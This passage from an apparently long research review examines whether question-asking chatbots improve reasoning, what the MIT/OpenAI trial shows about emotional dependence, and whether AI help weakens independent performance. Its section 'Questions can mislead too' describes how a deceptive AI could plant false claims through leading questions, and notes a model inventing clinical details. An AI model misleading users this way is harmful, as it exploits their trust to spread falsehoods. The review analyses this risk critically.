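When the chatbot in the trial asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation, but better on new ones afterwards (a correlation of 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This is the closest the trial comes to supporting Danry's 2026 remark that AIs which ask are better for learning than AIs which tell, and the evidence is weak. Judging by the percentages, the analysis covered only 48 cases. The result only just passed the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers looked at up to 21 strategies, so at least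 one such result could easily have appeared by chance.

Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with how well people judged the items before the chatbot discussed them. The researchers took this as a sign that questions may have helped people learn over the four weeks. But cause and effect could also run the other way. The chatbot was instructed to persuade people who were wrong and reinforce people who were right, so it may have asked more questions of those who were already doing well.

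Not every kind of question was associated with better results, either. People tended to do worse on new fake items after the chatbot asked about their confidence, with a correlation of −0.42. "How confident are you about your decision?" is one of the five questions in the prototype that Fischer's team showed to clinicians. The MIT correlation is too fragile to justify rejecting that question, but designers shouldn't assume that a question will help because it sounds reflective.

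#### Correcting a belief and teaching a skill

The trial's chatbot was closely modelled on one by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and that the reduction lasted. Their participants explained why they believed a particular theory, and the AI replied with counterarguments tailored to those reasons.

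This is compatible with the MIT result, because someone can permanently give up one conspiracy theory without getting better at recognising others. Costello and colleagues measured whether a belief changed and stayed changed, while Danry's team measured how well people did on items they had never discussed.

The conspiracy research poses a problem for AI that asks questions instead of giving answers. In follow-up experiments, the conversations no longer reduced belief in conspiracies when the AI tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. If the counterevidence is what changes people's minds, an AI that withholds it in order to ask questions may correct fewer false beliefs. The researchers who ran the MIT trial propose a hybrid that corrects beliefs immediately and builds skills over time. The order would matter a lot, since a person who has already read the answer has little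 reason to work through the question.

### Newer designs

Several newer projects try to keep the AI from revealing the answer. *Critical Inker* (2026) applies Socratic questioning to AI-assisted writing. The system identifies where a draft's argument is weak but makes the writer find the weakness. This approach suits writing better than news, because the argument is on the page and the writer usually knows what it was meant to establish. The most informative test would be to check whether the same person's next essay, written without the system, is better argued.

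In the classroom experiment reported in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), students investigated climate change with an assistant that pressed them for evidence and raised counterarguments they had missed, but refused to make the decision for them. They also had a short briefing on why a fluent answer isn't automatically correct, and worked only in supervised sessions. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder to know how much of any benefit would remain when a student uses an ordinary chatbot alone at home.

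Other designs change what the questions are about. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) have the AI examine the person's reasons for a decision, whereas most systems give reasons for the AI's decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests prompts that interrupt people before they accept an AI's plan for a task. One prompt asks them to identify the most critical step and imagine what would happen if it failed. The AI can't steer people towards a right answer to this question because there isn't one.

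All of these tools depend on people choosing to use them. *FallacyCheck* (Kronhardt, Zilt and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that checks news articles for fallacies without being asked and questions the reader about them. Once installed, it would reach people who never think to ask for such a check, but false alarms would quickly become annoying.

The 2025 workshop paper from Danry's group, which included plans for counter-arguments and feedback on logic, also had co-authors from outside the group. One was Tan, who had asked for real-world tests two years earlier. Another was Zana Buçinca, who had shown in 2021 with Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance. The workshop is a sign that other researchers take the idea seriously, but it adds no evidence beyond the experiments that the idea works.

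### Questions can mislead too

Danry's group has warned that a deceptive system could mislead people through questions as well as explanations. A question can imply a false claim without stating it. For example, a chatbot discussing the fake headline about Putin bombing Biden's villa could ask what Putin hoped to gain from the attack. This would encourage the user to think hard about Putin's motives while assuming that the attack happened.

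This can happen without any intent to deceive. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write questions for clinicians, a few of the questions mentioned details, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the patient data. A clinician might waste time looking for the result, or assume that the software had seen it. The researchers suggest giving the model reliable medical information, which should make such errors rarer but wouldn't stop someone who wanted to mislead.

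The sense of ownership that Danry welcomed in 2023 could make the problem worse. People who feel they reached a conclusion themselves may have less reason to check it than people who know a machine gave it to them. The 2023 experiment couldn't detect this, because its AI never asked a question that pointed towards a wrong answer. The group could test this by repeating its experiment on deceptive explanations with each explanation rewritten as a question.

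## Does regular chatbot use make people dependent?

The largest study of regular chatbot use that Danry has co-written is a four-week trial by the Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. People who spent more time with the chatbot were more emotionally dependent on it, but the trial can't show that the chatbot caused this, and it didn't test anyone's reasoning. Experiments that did test thinking suggest that people who get answers from an AI may do somewhat worse on similar problems straight afterwards, but it's much less clear how long this lasts.

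### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 adults exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. Cathy Mengying Fang, a graduate student at the Media Lab, led the trial and has been its main spokesperson. Danry is the third of eleven authors, four of whom are from OpenAI.

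The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation, which could be about anything, personal topics or non-personal topics. This produced nine combinations, with roughly 109 people in each.

Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness (how alone and isolated a person feels), socialising (how much contact they have with family and friends), emotional dependence (how much they need and miss the chatbot) and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use, of the kind associated with addiction). The last two overlap, but someone could miss a chatbot badly while using it for only ten minutes a day.

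### What the researchers assigned and what people chose

The researchers assigned the mode and the kind of conversation at random, so any differences between the groups can be read as causal, but there were hardly any. In the latest version of the paper, from October 2025, neither mode nor conversation type had a significant effect on loneliness or socialising. Personal conversations were associated with slightly lower emotional dependence (a coefficient of −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.00) and slightly lower problematic use (−0.04). The result for dependence is right at the usual threshold for significance, and in their abstract Fang and colleagues treat the experimental conditions as having no significant effects. If the result is real, it goes against the natural assumption that intimate conversations make people more dependent.

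Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so these results only compare ways of using one. If all nine versions had made people lonelier by the same amount, the comparison would not have revealed it.

Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and those who used it more had worse results on all four outcomes. In the March 2025 version, Fang and colleagues reported regression coefficients for daily usage time of 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising, 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for problematic use. In the revised abstract, they still report that people who voluntarily used the chatbot more "showed consistently worse outcomes".

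Participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for. The link with heavy use therefore probably depends a lot on a minority who used it much more.

Time with a chatbot might make people lonelier by replacing time with friends, or lonely people might turn to a chatbot because they have fewer friends to talk to. A bereavement or a lost job could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use. Measuring how lonely people are at the start of a study doesn't fully solve this problem, because their circumstances can get worse during the study.

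The correlation is even less surprising for emotional dependence. A person who feels a need for a chatbot will use it more, so heavy use is partly a result of the dependence that the questionnaire measures.

In AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025), Fang asked whether loneliness was increasing chatbot use or the reverse. She wanted future studies to include a group that didn't use AI. Researchers could also randomly assign how long people use a chatbot each day, for example five minutes for some and forty for others.

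Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included a control group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Among 183 people, using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but the researchers had not assigned people to see it that way. A study of this size could miss a modest harm, or a serious one that affects only a few people.

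A longer study had less reassuring results. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected later. Loneliness could be leading people to chatbots, and chatbots could then be making some of them lonelier.

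### How the headlines changed the result

OpenAI published a second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), at the same time as the first version of the trial. It surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and analysed conversations on the platform. The heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence. Journalists often reported the two studies together, which made it easy to treat the second study's correlations as if they came from a randomised trial.

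Tech.co had the boldest headline, *Study Finds ChatGPT Is Addictive*, although the article reported only a correlation. Fortune was more cautious, but its headline, *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely* (Nolan, 2025), still suggested that chatbot use might cause loneliness. The article described the two as possibly "linked". Gizmodo noted that the people who felt more alone after heavy use had tended to feel alone beforehand.

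Jason Phang, a co-author at OpenAI, said in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, "These are correlations from a preliminary study." Platformer correctly reported that the studies did not show heavy use causing loneliness, but it also said they suggested that lonely people seek out chatbots, which the trial can't establish either.

Fang also warned in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* against concluding that more use would necessarily harm people. She noted that the trial had no group without a chatbot.

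The coverage is also out of date on voice mode. The revised paper reports no significant effect of mode, whereas Platformer and AI Frontiers both reported that voice mode seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence, at least at moderate levels of use. The researchers had assigned mode at random, so that claim was a better candidate for a causal finding than anything in the headlines.

Journalists quoted Fang, Phang and two other co-authors, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI and Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT. No public comment by Danry on the trial is easy to find, so the warnings about loneliness shouldn't be attributed to him personally.

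### Needing a chatbot and thinking less

Danry's 2026 talk warns that AI could make people dependent, passive and less able to reason. The trial can support at most the claim about dependence, and only emotional dependence. Emotional dependence on a chatbot and reliance on it for reasoning can occur separately. For example, someone might miss their nightly conversation with a chatbot terribly and still make every decision alone.

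Trust may connect the two kinds of dependence. In Fang's trial, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. In Danry's experiment on deceptive explanations, people who trusted AI more were easier to mislead. But neither study varied people's trust, so neither shows that trust caused these outcomes. For example, a person who likes chatbots might give high ratings on every question about them.

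The group's four-week news trial tested people's judgement without AI, but it had no comparison group. Better evidence on whether AI weakens thinking comes from other teams.

### Taking the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. It reports three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had to work on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

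| Final three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so weaker participants were more likely to remain in the AI group.

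Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with worked solutions, so that both groups lost some help before the final test. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not. The second experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people did worse without the AI, but weak evidence that they gave up more. Liu and colleagues also report the broader pattern in reading comprehension.

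The lower scores may reflect a missed chance to improve rather than a lost ability. The comparison group had just practised on 11 problems, while many people in the AI group had copied the AI's answers. Missing that practice still matters, especially for a student, but it is different from an adult becoming worse at something they could already do. Participants also earned the same amount whether or not they answered correctly, so they had little reason to work hard once the AI was taken away.

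Performance seemed to depend on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. This resembles Danry's distinction between AI that tells and AI that asks, except that participants chose how to use the AI.

That choice makes the comparison hard to interpret. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group, even though both had worked without AI help. The non-users were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the three easy problems in the first test hadn't revealed it. People who asked for answers may also have differed from the start.

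In another 2026 experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, some of the gains people made with an AI assistant carried over to a follow-up exercise without it. People with less education improved modestly, and there was no evidence of harm in either education group. Like the experiments by Liu's team, the exercise tested only short-run performance. A good explanation or example from an AI can evidently teach people something, at least when the next task is similar enough.

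By contrast, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The researchers randomly varied the cost of getting help, but each person decided whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. The study also found that people did worse alone than their scores with the AI suggested, so a teacher or employer who sees only the assisted work could easily overestimate what they can do without it.

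Evidence from schools and workplaces covers longer periods. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse later without it. A version designed to guide students partly reduced the harm. They also cite a 2025 study by Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. These results matter more for Danry's argument than a 15-minute session on fractions, because students are supposed to keep what they learn.

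There is less evidence about skills that people already have. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that in colonoscopies performed without AI, Polish doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have become less attentive when working without AI, but the study was observational, and changes in patients or workload could also have contributed.

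### The calculator reply

Handing mental work to a tool, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, is often sensible. People use calculators so they can focus on more useful things. On this view, a worse score without AI is no more alarming than a worse score without a calculator. It matters only if people will have to do the task alone, or if the skill is useful for something else.

Research on calculators gives this reply some support. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that average students who used them alongside normal teaching generally improved at working on paper, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hinder basic skills. This suggests that a tool can harm people who are still learning the basics even if it doesn't harm those who already know them.

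The calculator reply works much better for fractions than for reading comprehension. Many adults would be happy never to add fractions again, but people need reading comprehension to understand the AI's answer and to notice when it doesn't address what they asked.

The same goes for judging whether an argument is sound. Chatbots sometimes get things wrong, and a user who has stopped practising that judgement will find it harder to tell when. Being unable to check a calculator does little harm, because calculators almost never get a sum wrong.
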